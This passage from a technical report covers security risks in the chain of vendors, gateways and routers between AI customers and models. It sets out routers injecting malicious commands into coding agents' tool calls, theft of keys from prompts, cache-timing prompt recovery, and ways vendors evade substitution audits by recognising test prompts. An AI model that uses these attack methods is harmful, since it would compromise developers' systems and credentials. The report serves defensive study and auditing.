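The vendor is better placed to notice the preparation, which here involves enrolling more than 93,000 faces and comparing them all with the same 200. But the attacker is a paying customer, and a legitimate customer might also upload a large collection. Paik and colleagues suggest that vendors add random noise to their scores, since small errors seem to have weakened the attack on Rekognition. They did not test this, and an integrator cannot add the noise itself because the attacker queries the vendor directly.

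A new model version may force the attacker to start again, but existing face collections stay on their original version, so they could remain vulnerable to an older set of faces.

### Keeping the vendor's name secret

An integrator might try to prevent these attacks by not revealing which vendor it uses. Paik and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this could help, because they also tested Rekognition with master faces made from a public model, as an attacker who did not know the vendor might. With 30 attempts at an FMR of 1 in 100,000, these faces matched 0.057% of people in CASIA-WebFace, little better than the 0.045% for strangers' faces and far below the 0.153% for master faces made with Rekognition. But hiding the vendor would not have helped with five attempts at an FMR of 1 in 10,000, where the public model's faces matched 0.189% of people and those made with Rekognition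 matched 0.158%.

The vendor's name is hard to keep secret, however. Paik and colleagues point out that data-protection rules such as the EU's GDPR often require companies to explain how they handle face data, and in some cases to disclose that other companies are involved. A company may be able to disclose that it uses a vendor without naming it, but AWS and Tencent also publish lists of customers. An integrator would have to keep its own name off such lists and prevent its privacy notices, job advertisements and former staff from revealing the vendor.

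Even without a leak, the attacker may need only a short list of possible vendors. Suppose three vendors are equally likely and the attacker divides 30 attempts evenly among them. The ten attempts with the right set would match about 0.051% of people, and the other 20 might add 0.03% if they did no better than strangers' faces. The total, about 0.08%, is roughly half of what an attacker who knew the vendor could achieve, and the attack would cost an extra $200.

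Keeping the encoder secret seems to protect a document search even less, since Garra and colleagues could usually identify the encoder from the search's answers alone. They conclude that hiding the model adds little security. An integrator could watch for the strange-looking queries they used, but if the search returns ranked results, an attacker needs only 20 ordinary queries to identify the encoder.

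None of these fingerprinting studies tested a face login, which returns only a yes or a no and may lock after a few failures. The vendor's name might stay secret longer there, but the integrator could not tell when an attacker had worked it out.

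## What the companies between customer and model can read and change

A gateway or reseller relays a product's requests to the model vendor, so it knows which vendor the product uses, something an outsider may have to guess. It also receives the full text of every prompt and answer, and it can change either. The encryption that protects ordinary web traffic does not prevent this.

### Encryption from one company to the next

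Web traffic normally uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), which encrypts the connection between two computers. Someone listening on the network cannot read the data or alter it unnoticed, and the customer's software can check that it has reached the address it requested. When a customer uses a gateway, that address is the gateway's, so the first connection ends there and the gateway can read the request without breaking any encryption.

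Let x be the integrator's prompt. The gateway receives x and sends a prompt x′ to the host. The host runs its model f and returns y = f(x′), and the gateway sends the integrator an answer y′. TLS ensures that each message arrives as its sender sent it. It does not ensure that

x′ = x and y′ = y

because any change happens inside the gateway, between the two connections. Honest gateways make changes too, for example to convert a request into the format a particular host expects, so a difference is not in itself a sign of an attack.

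A route can include several such companies. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes an example from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), a study of these routes. A developer buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from an aggregator, and the aggregator sends its requests through OpenRouter, which picks a host. All four companies can read the prompt. The developer has entered only the reseller's address and cannot see the rest of the route.

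### Reading, retaining, altering and redirecting

An intermediary can misuse its position in four ways, which leave different traces.

| Action | Example | Can the customer notice? | Does a promise not to store data rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Scanning prompts for passwords | No | No |
| Retaining | Keeping a log of prompts and answers | Only if someone later uses what the log contains | Yes |
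| Altering | Replacing a command in an answer | Only if the result looks wrong | No |
| Redirecting | Passing requests to a company the customer has never heard of | Seldom | Only if the promise also binds that company |

Customers could easily detect altered answers if the model's provider signed them, since a changed answer would no longer match its signature. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs the commands its models return. A company between the customer and the model can also redirect a request to a cheaper model than the customer ordered.

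A dishonest company can do any of these things, and so can an intruder at an honest one. The customer loses the same data either way. A contract or the threat of lost business can deter the company, but does little about an intruder the company has not noticed. Honest companies also make mistakes, such as forwarding requests to the wrong place.

### A test of 428 routers

Altered answers are most dangerous for agents, which are language models that can act through software tools. An agent's model returns tool calls, which are structured instructions such as "install this package", and a program on the user's computer carries them out. Xie and colleagues point out that a coding agent's tool calls have the same authority as the developer. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) similarly notes that file edits and shell commands can change a software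 project, not just the text a developer reads.

To find out how often routers abuse this position, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid ones from sellers on Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese second-hand marketplace) and shops hosted by Shopify. They collected another 400 free routers from public online communities. Crosley describes the test, which had four stages:

1. Open an account with the router.
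2. Run a coding agent through it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on tasks that involve commands, files and software packages.
3. Carry out every tool call that comes back, and record network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. Have a second agent review anything suspicious and decide whether it is malicious.

The researchers counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced part of a tool call with a command or package that an attacker controlled. They also sent working but worthless AWS keys through the routers and watched for anyone using them.

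| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Used one of the researchers' AWS keys | 0 | 17 |
| Took money with a planted Ethereum key | 0 | 1 |

Nine routers injected code. Seventeen used AWS keys, and one emptied a cryptocurrency account that held less than $50. That router may also be one of the 17, so either 17 or 18 routers misused credentials.

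One router that hid its behaviour acted only after handling 50 requests, so an integrator who tried ten before signing up would have found nothing wrong. Another acted only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval and the project was written in Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues may have missed other routers whose conditions their tests did not meet, so nine is a minimum for this sample.

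The study's sample is narrow. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and two open-source programs, sub2api and new-api, accounted for most of the free ones. The study did not cover gateways sold to large companies or test OpenRouter, so its 2% injection rate is weak evidence about the gateways a bank or hospital would use.

The sample of 28 paid routers also provides little evidence about whether paid routers are safer than free ones. If paid routers misused AWS keys as often as the free ones did (17 in 400), a random sample of 28 would still include no offenders about 30% of the time. One case of code injection in such a sample would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%.

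Liu and colleagues also built their own malicious router to test whether popular agent programs would notice altered tool calls. They sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through each of four programs, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. One attack replaced the address from which the agent would download software, and another swapped a package name for a similar one that an attacker had registered. The altered calls arrived in a valid format 100% of the time in the first attack and 99.6% in the second, and none of the four programs checked whether the call was the one the model had produced. A sandbox or a request for the user's approval could still have stopped the commands from running.

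### Stolen keys and borrowed relays

Some routers are cheap because someone else pays for the model. Willison (2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers who pool API keys from many sources. They abuse free trials, send requests through companies' unprotected support chatbots, and sometimes pay with stolen credit cards or reverse the payment afterwards. The software they use, mostly one-api and new-api, is legitimate, and ordinary companies use it too.

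A customer of such a reseller may share a key with strangers. Liu and colleagues deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in chat groups where router operators trade access. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key, but whoever controlled the account could see the traffic.

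In a second experiment, the researchers set up poorly protected relays on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. The relays received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Router operators, or others like them, then added the relays to routes that real customers were using. About 2 billion tokens passed through the relays, and the researchers observed 440 Codex sessions containing 99 different credentials.

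The people running those sessions could not see that their requests passed through a stranger's relay. A malicious relay owner could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions, 401 of which (91%) were running commands without asking for approval. An honest operator that uses a weak password can therefore put customers at risk without knowing they exist.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

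Buying from a better-known company reduces some of these risks, but such companies can have break-ins too. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a test by the security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing planted secrets. It found signs of break-ins at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them.

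A planted secret of this kind is called a canary. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains how Dragos used them. Some were working AWS keys for empty accounts with full logging. Dragos put each key in exactly one prompt and recorded the model, route and privacy setting. Nobody has a legitimate reason to try an AWS key found in a stranger's prompt, so any login attempt shows that someone read that prompt. The log also gives the time and internet address of the attempt.

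In the largest break-in, the thief used a couple of hundred keys that Dragos had sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief had stolen every request from those periods. Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the thief was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. The theft of the rejected requests is hard to explain otherwise.

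The attacker tried some keys within hours, searched the accounts for stored files and passwords, and attempted to switch on Amazon's hosted language models and to create new users to keep access. Secrets from two of the providers turned up together on one rented server, which suggests that the same attacker had broken into both. Constantin (2026), in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*, adds that the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, and that Dragos considers it almost certain the attackers copied those too.

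Other leaks involved no break-in. On one marketplace for model access, each request goes to whichever seller offers the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers offered very low prices, logged the prompts they received and tried out the secrets in them. One person on a home connection in France manually entered passwords from two prompts. The operator of another router was sending part of its traffic to this marketplace without telling customers, but told Dragos that it had stopped.

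### What a canary cannot detect

A canary reveals a theft only if someone uses the secret. Suppose a thief copies a share s of all requests and tries a share u of the stolen keys. If the thief chooses at random, the chance that at least one of n canaries gives the theft away is

1 − (1 − su)ⁿ

With s = 0.1% and u = 10%, a company that plants 20 canaries has a 0.2% chance of noticing a thief. With 10,000 canaries, the chance is 63%. If the thief only reads business documents and never uses the keys, u is zero and the company won't notice however many canaries it plants. The true number of break-ins may therefore be higher than three. A canary in a prompt also can't show whether anyone altered the answer.

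Finding where a key was stolen takes more work, since every company on the route could read it. Dragos can compare routes to narrow this down. If keys sent to one host through several gateways are all stolen, but keys sent through the same gateways to other hosts are not, the theft probably happened at that host. Dragos also mapped routes by including image links that point to its own servers and by sending slightly faulty requests, which return error messages that show the systems the requests passed through. Several hundred of the roughly 2,000 routes it traced included a system it could not identify.

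Planted web links are weaker evidence than planted keys, because a security scanner or search tool may open a link automatically. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that large US providers also opened some of its planted links. One provider did so more than two months after a single request to its search service, which shows that it kept the link but not why.

### Promises not to keep data

Many hosts offer zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they do not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. In two of the three break-ins, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag. The setting could still have worked as described, because an intruder who copies requests as they arrive does not need the host to store them.

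Dragos also found a case where the setting seems to have made no difference. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the planted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked as ZDR or "no data collection". This also happened when Dragos bought the lab's models from US hosts, which suggests that some of those hosts were passing prompts on.

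Someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after the request, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the link's first eight characters. A stored copy of the link would have been enough to post it, although KBY Technologies reports the incident as proof that someone had a stored copy of the full prompt.

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it said that it had removed three providers, notified all customers who might be affected, and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. OpenRouter included some of these endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 are proven violations. It has not named the providers it removed, which may or may not be the three where Dragos found break-ins.

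OpenRouter also said that the findings showed no breach of its systems. It is adapting Dragos's method for regular checks and examining whether providers forward requests to third parties. Before this, an integrator who selected "ZDR only" relied on each provider's assurances.

Several providers have published explanations. The table is based on Cornelißen's account and, for MiniMax, on anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

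| Provider | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent published an access token by mistake. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials. | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of the usual protections and could read requests during processing. | One model, requests through OpenRouter from 21 October to 8 November |
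| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself. | No dates given |
| MiniMax | A security monitor extracted web links from some forwarded requests, stored them and opened some of them. | Included requests marked ZDR |

Zero data retention (ZDR) would have prevented the leak at Together, where the thief took stored samples, but not the one at Phala, where the attacker read requests as they came in. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. At Novita, a customer's agreement with one company did not necessarily bind the other company that received the data.

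MiniMax said in its 24 November notice that it had switched off the monitor on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links from its security logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the opened links. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and advised its customers to treat any secret sent to three of those models as exposed. Dragos has not said whether MiniMax is the lab in its report. A monitor that stores links could explain both the automatic visits and the chat message, but it would still conflict with what customers understood ZDR to mean.

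### LiteLLM and the keys to many vendors

An integrator can avoid gateway companies by running gateway software itself, but it then depends on whoever writes the software. Attackers tampered with official releases of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, twice in 2026.

In March, hackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages. Investigators later linked the attack to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

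Accounts of the cause differ. Liu and colleagues attribute the attack to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of a private one with the same name. *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, Help Net Security's report on their study, repeats that explanation. Crosley traces the attack to a publishing token that the attackers stole by compromising Trivy, a security tool. A stolen token fits better with Martin's report that malicious versions of LiteLLM itself appeared on PyPI.

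The October attack began with a much older mistake. Martin describes the chain on the basis of LiteLLM's own analysis:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents.
2. Staff noticed and removed the file, but they did not cancel the key.
3. In October, an attacker used the key to enter LiteLLM's internal tools.
4. There the attacker found an access token that gave control of all of LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub.
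5. The attacker got past several further controls and published version 1.107.0, which contained software for stealing credentials.
6. Customers installed it as a normal update.

Removing a file does not affect copies that people have already made, but cancelling the key in May would have broken the attack chain. Customers could not have detected the problem by checking the package's source, because it was the official one.

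The release was available for about two hours. The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, but the number of victims is probably lower because one company's automated systems can download a package many times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen AWS credentials to see which of Amazon's AI models they gave access to. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

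The malicious code ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even if the program being run did not use LiteLLM. LiteLLM's maintainers therefore told anyone who had installed the release on an internet-connected computer to replace every password and key that the computer could access.

A gateway can hold many vendor keys. Suppose a company has ten applications and buys models from six vendors. If each application holds only the two keys it needs, a break-in at one application exposes two keys and that application's prompts, while a break-in at a shared gateway exposes all six keys and the prompts of all ten applications. Stolen keys are easier to replace with a gateway, because staff have six keys to change in one place instead of 20 copies in ten places, but they first have to notice the theft. If a commercial gateway stores its customers' own vendor keys, one break-in could affect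 every customer who deposited a key.

An attacker may be able to steal keys without a malicious release. Crosley describes a flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in August 2026. Anyone with a login to a company's gateway, such as a contractor with permission to use one model, could make the gateway send the company's vendor keys to an address of their choice. The software blocked some settings that could redirect a request, but its blocklist was incomplete and it did not check settings nested inside other fields. LiteLLM had fixed the flaw by the time it published the advisory.

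Microsoft (2026) observed attacks on a LiteLLM gateway and two other kinds of AI software. The intruders wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could turn into money. These systems attract attackers because they combine keys, data and permission to run programs.

### What other customers can learn from response times

When customers share a prompt cache, which stores work from earlier prompts for reuse, one customer can sometimes learn about another's prompts without breaking into anything. A guess that matches the beginning of someone else's recent prompt gets a faster response. Gu and colleagues found shared caches at seven of the 17 providers they audited.

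An attacker can recover a prompt much more easily by guessing one token at a time. If the prompt contains a six-digit code, with each digit as one token, and the attacker already knows everything before it, trying the ten possibilities for each digit in turn takes at most 10 × 6 = 60 guesses. Guessing the whole code at once could take a million. The token-by-token method works only if the host reuses partial matches at the level of single tokens. If it reuses work only in blocks of many tokens, the attacker must guess a whole block before seeing any difference in response time. Network delays also make the timing measurements less precise.

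Zhou and colleagues cite two demonstrations on open-source software for running models. In one, Song and colleagues tested guesses about other users' prompts. In the other, an attack called PromptPeek reconstructed prompts token by token. Gu and colleagues also used response times to infer part of the design of one of OpenAI's embedding models.

A host can prevent this by keeping each account's stored work separate. But a gateway often sends many customers' requests through the same account, which may undo that protection. Unless the gateway identifies the customer behind each request, the host would treat all the customers as one and could let them share stored work.

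## Whether the promised model was run

A gateway or host can cheat its customers without stealing anything, by answering with a cheaper model than the one they pay for. This violates service integrity, the goal that the model and the bill match the contract. Zhou and colleagues express that goal as two conditions, which must hold for every request x in the customer's workload:

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

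c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

In the first condition, M* is the model in the contract and S is whatever actually answers. Language models choose their words partly at random, so S(x) and M*(x) stand for the probabilities of all possible answers. D is an agreed measure of the distance between these two sets of probabilities, and ε allows for harmless differences. In the second condition, τ(x) is the number of tokens the service used, π is the published pricing rule and c is the amount billed.

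For example, at $10 per million tokens, a request that uses 2,000 tokens should cost $0.02. A vendor that reports 3,000 tokens and charges $0.03 breaks the second condition, even if the answer is good. If the vendor instead makes the model produce 1,000 needless hidden reasoning tokens and bills for them, the bill is correct, but the vendor breaks the first condition because Zhou and colleagues count hidden tokens as part of the output.

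| Change | Example | Is service integrity broken? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret substitution | A reseller answers some requests with a smaller model | Yes |
| Undisclosed compression | A host stores the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 | Yes, if the outputs move by more than ε |
| Announced update | The developer replaces a version after giving notice | No, if the contract allows it |
| Numerical variation | A different graphics processor rounds differently | No |
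| False billing | The vendor reports tokens it never used | Yes |

A test of outputs can only estimate the distance D, so it cannot distinguish a substituted model from a compressed model or a changed setting that produces the same D.

### Comparing an API with reference weights

If a model's weights are public, a customer can run the model privately and compare its answers with the API's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. They measured how alike two answers are by counting the positions where both have the same character, then calculated

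MMD = (average within the reference answers) + (average within the API's answers) − 2 × (average between the two sets)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two sets of answers by adding the average agreement within each set and subtracting twice the average agreement between the sets. If answers to a prompt agree in 30 positions on average, both within each set and between the sets, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If answers from different sets agree in only 24 positions on average, it is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. To find out whether 12 could be chance, the customer shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance. The test flags the API if fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of at least 12, so an API that runs exactly like the reference has at most a 5% chance of being flagged.

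The power of a test is the share of real changes it detects. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the MMD test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five open models. It detected the mildest compression, from 32 bits to 16, much less often.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, covering nine companies and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven endpoints produced outputs that differed from those of Meta's weights. At the test's 1% false-alarm rate, about 0.3 failures would be expected if all 31 endpoints had run Meta's weights correctly. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But a company running the promised model could also have failed if it had implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. Together AI passed every test. Liang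 co-founded the company, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest.

### Honest differences and false alarms

The MMD test sends each prompt several times, which a vendor could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt once:

1. Send the API 100 ordinary user prompts.
2. Generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference weights.
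3. Score every answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens its tokens fall.
4. For each prompt, find the share of reference answers that score lower than the API's answer.

If the API runs the same model, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 would mean the API's answers are unusually unlikely under the reference model.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over every level of substitution, from no requests substituted to all of them. For 4-bit versions of three models, the rank test averaged 39% to 64% and the MMD test 21% to 63%. For 8-bit versions, neither test averaged more than 16%.

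A test can raise a false alarm even when the weights are identical. When Zhu and colleagues moved a model to a different graphics processor, the rank test flagged it in 6% to 9% of trials and the MMD test in 8% to 14%, although the target for both was 5%. The MMD test also flagged one Hugging Face endpoint every time, mostly because the service left out a space at the start of each answer.

Settings make a bigger difference than hardware. Honest hosts choose different defaults for the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and for penalties on repeated words. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran two open models under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and raised each test's alarm threshold until none of them triggered it. At these thresholds, the rank and MMD tests with 200 requests never detected a seller who replaced 10% of the answers.

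Their own test relies on the fact that a setting shifts all the answers, while partial substitution leaves a few odd ones. For each answer, it calculates

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / (standard deviation of the surprise)

where a token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability under the claimed model. The test picks the one temperature that brings the average z closest to zero, then counts the answers that still have a z above 3.

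On 26 honest endpoints, this test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and answer length. The allowance for settings was essential because, without the repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits of short answers. The test did worst when the substitute was the model's previous version, and it never detected 10% substitution in long answers in that case.

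The legitimate configurations also included compressed models, so the test is designed to tolerate some compression. In audits with short answers, it flagged endpoints that openly used 4-bit weights at most 1.3% of the time. A customer who objects to compression would need a stricter test and would have to accept more false alarms or pay for more queries.

A host can make the comparison much more precise by sharing the random seed it used to generate an answer. *DiFR* (2025) explains that generation is nearly deterministic once the seed is known, so the customer can check for one particular answer instead of a range of plausible ones.

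### Closed models

Only the developer has the weights of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. A customer who buys access through a gateway or reseller can compare the answers it returns with those from the developer's official API. A customer of the official API can compare the API's current answers only with its earlier ones, which can reveal a change but cannot show that the model was the promised one to begin with.

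*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares relays with official APIs by asking about obscure numerical facts, such as the height of a minor mountain. A model might always give the same wrong height, while other models give different ones. The auditor keeps the questions the official model answers consistently, right or wrong. In one test, official models repeated 84% to 93% of their earlier answers to such questions, while other models matched only 44% to 79% of those answers.

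For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the auditor kept 224 questions, and the official model gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them, or about three. Because that rate could be low by chance, the test uses its 99% upper confidence limit, about 4.4%. At that rate, a relay's answers would differ from the official model's on about ten questions. The chance of 16 or more differences would be under 5%, so the test flags any relay that reaches 16. Of six relays that sold the model, four differed on 2.2% to 5.4% of the questions and passed. The other two differed on 13.4% and 43.8% and failed.

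In tests with known models, the method caught all 155 cases where a model from the same or a lower price tier had replaced the promised one, and it raised no false alarms in 16 checks. It also raised none in 30 checks with varied instructions, temperatures and retrieved documents, while the MMD test raised 29. The method's true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 10%, because 30 checks are too few to rule that out.

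### Audits of resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", which resell closed models in places where the developers do not offer them. They found 17 such services, used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them in late 2025. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends an endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

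In a test on six endpoints whose models the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged endpoints running the promised model 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The MMD test had a similar false-alarm rate, 4.67%, but missed 18.67% of substitutions. At LLMmap's rate, 24 endpoints running the promised model would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for 11 flagged endpoints.

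Some of the individual matches look doubtful, though. Two endpoints matched a larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini, and a reseller would gain nothing from that swap. Two others were advertised as GPT-5 but matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model. They scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition, and a model that small should have done far worse. LLMmap may be better at detecting a difference than at identifying the substitute model.

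A service whose model matches the advertised one can still perform worse than the official API. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% for the official API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers limited the model's reasoning to save money.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official API's. The largest gap was for Claude Opus 5, which answered 40.9% correctly through one relay and 100% through the official API.

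Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price had at least one flagged model, compared with two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link is only suggestive.

When Wu and colleagues repeated 35 of the comparisons 11 to 18 days later, nine flags remained, five had disappeared and two were new. One relay's version of Astra had matched the official accuracy in the first round but fell 25 percentage points short in the second. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This is consistent with the relay sending part of its traffic to an older model.

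The method can also miss substitutes that resemble the original. In simulations where a quarter of Astra's answers were replaced, it always flagged the substitution when the replacements came from Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 4% of the time when they came from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from Astra's family.

| Audit | Tested | Flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 endpoints for open models | 11 (35%) | 1% by design |
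| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs | 11 (46%) | 3% on known models |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28 endpoints on six relay platforms | 7 (25%) | None in 16 checks |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | 36 relay–model pairs at 20 relays | 14 (39%) in the first round | None in 2,000 simulations |

None of these samples was random, and the tests measured different things, so the percentages do not show whether substitution is becoming more common. A flag does not prove fraud, since added instructions or a stricter refusal policy can also change a model's answers.

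### Checking the bill

None of these comparisons can verify the bill, which is the second condition. Wu and colleagues checked it by sending identical requests to the relays and the official APIs and comparing the reported input tokens. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more tokens than the official API. Three relays counted more than 4,400 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36.

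Six relays let customers look up their balance. All six deducted, to the cent, the price of the reported tokens at the listed rates. One of them was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. That relay may have added a long hidden instruction to every request, or it may have inflated the count. Customers cannot tell which, and checking the invoice against the price list would not reveal either practice.

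Output tokens are harder to check because the customer never receives the hidden reasoning text and so cannot count its tokens. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues showing that these hidden tokens often outnumber the tokens in the answer more than tenfold.

### Can customers rely on testing?

Anyone can test an API, but testing will reliably expose a cheating vendor only if the customer has a trustworthy reference for comparison, the vendor cannot recognise the tests, and the vendor treats all customers alike.

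Official answers for comparison are often unavailable where the risk is greatest. Many people use shadow APIs because they cannot access the official one. They could rely on an auditor in another country, but the auditor might not receive the same service as they do.

A vendor that recognises a test can answer it with the genuine model. If it secretly replaces a share ρ of ordinary answers but recognises a share r of the test prompts, the substitution rate in the test is only

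ρ(1 − r)

With ρ = 25% and r = 80%, that is 5%. In one of Mei and colleagues' tests, where the substitute was the previous version of an open model, this change would cut the chance of detection from 98% to 19%. Fixed question lists are the easiest to recognise, so Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts. Fang and colleagues generate new questions. Neither method is secure against a vendor that knows exactly what to look for.

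Sending more queries makes substitution easier to detect, but the number needed rises quickly as ρ, the fraction of queries the substitute answers, gets smaller. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) shows that this number can grow as slowly as roughly 1/ρ if a single answer can reveal the substitute, but grows as roughly 1/ρ² if the substitute only shifts an average. If ρ falls from 10% to 1%, the customer needs about 10 times as many queries in the first case and 100 times as many in the second.

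Vendors do not always treat customers alike. Fang and colleagues found seven platforms that openly sold the same Claude models at a lower and a higher rate. They flagged Claude Opus 4.6 at the lower rate on five of the seven platforms and at the higher rate on one. An integrator therefore learns most by testing repeatedly through the same account, price tier and region as its product.

### When an encoder changes

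An encoder gives the same input nearly the same embedding every time, so a change of encoder is easier to detect than a change of language model. The change can also do more harm, because the integrator compares new embeddings with ones it stored months earlier.

In the face login, the stored template is t = (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and the threshold is 0.9. Suppose the vendor introduces a new encoder that returns (b, −a, c) wherever the old one returned (a, b, c). This is a rotation, so the new encoder is exactly as accurate as the old one once the integrator enrols everyone again. Until then, the user's new photo gives (0.48, −0.60, 0.64) instead of (0.60, 0.48, 0.64), so its similarity to t drops from 0.9856 to 0.28 and the system locks the user out. The system also admits a stranger whose old embedding was (−0.60, 0.48, 0.64), with a similarity of 0.41, because the new encoder maps that stranger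 exactly to t.

AWS keeps each Rekognition face collection on the model version that created it, so new embeddings remain comparable with the stored ones. If a vendor does change the model, an integrator running a document search can embed the passages again, but one running a face login who has deleted the enrolment photos has to ask every user for a new one.

Re-embedding everything does not correct the threshold. Suppose strangers' similarities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A threshold of 0.372 then gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000. If the standard deviation under the new encoder is 0.12, the same threshold gives an FMR of about 9.7 in 10,000. At the entrance to a building with 1,000 employees, a stranger's chance of matching at least one of them would rise from about 10% to 62%, if matches are independent. Restoring the old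 FMR would require a threshold of 0.446. Scores can also move the other way, as they did for the Pinecone customer whose old threshold became useless after switching OpenAI encoders.

An integrator can detect such changes with a fixed set of reference inputs:

1. When setting the threshold, embed 100 ordinary texts or photos and save the results.
2. Send the same inputs again every day.
3. Compare each new embedding with the saved one. Apart from rounding, the similarity should be 1.
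4. If it is lower, stop mixing new embeddings with old ones and measure the FMR again.

If a service returns only scores, the integrator can instead save the scores of fixed pairs of photos. If the vendor at first sends only 5% of requests to the new version, the probability that at least one of 100 inputs reaches it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

Similar checks exist for language models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tests whether a model has changed between two dates by sending one short fixed prompt and recording the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. One prompt can be enough because fine-tuning or compression usually affects all of a model's weights. This works only if the API returns probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the same question for an ordinary user of a black-box API.

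Reference inputs show that the encoder has changed, but 100 of them are far too few to measure a small FMR. To show with 95% confidence that the FMR is below 1 in 10,000, the integrator needs about 30,000 comparisons between different people with no matches. Photos of 246 people provide that many pairs, but pairs that share a person are not fully independent, so a careful integrator would use more people.

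## Protections and who can apply them

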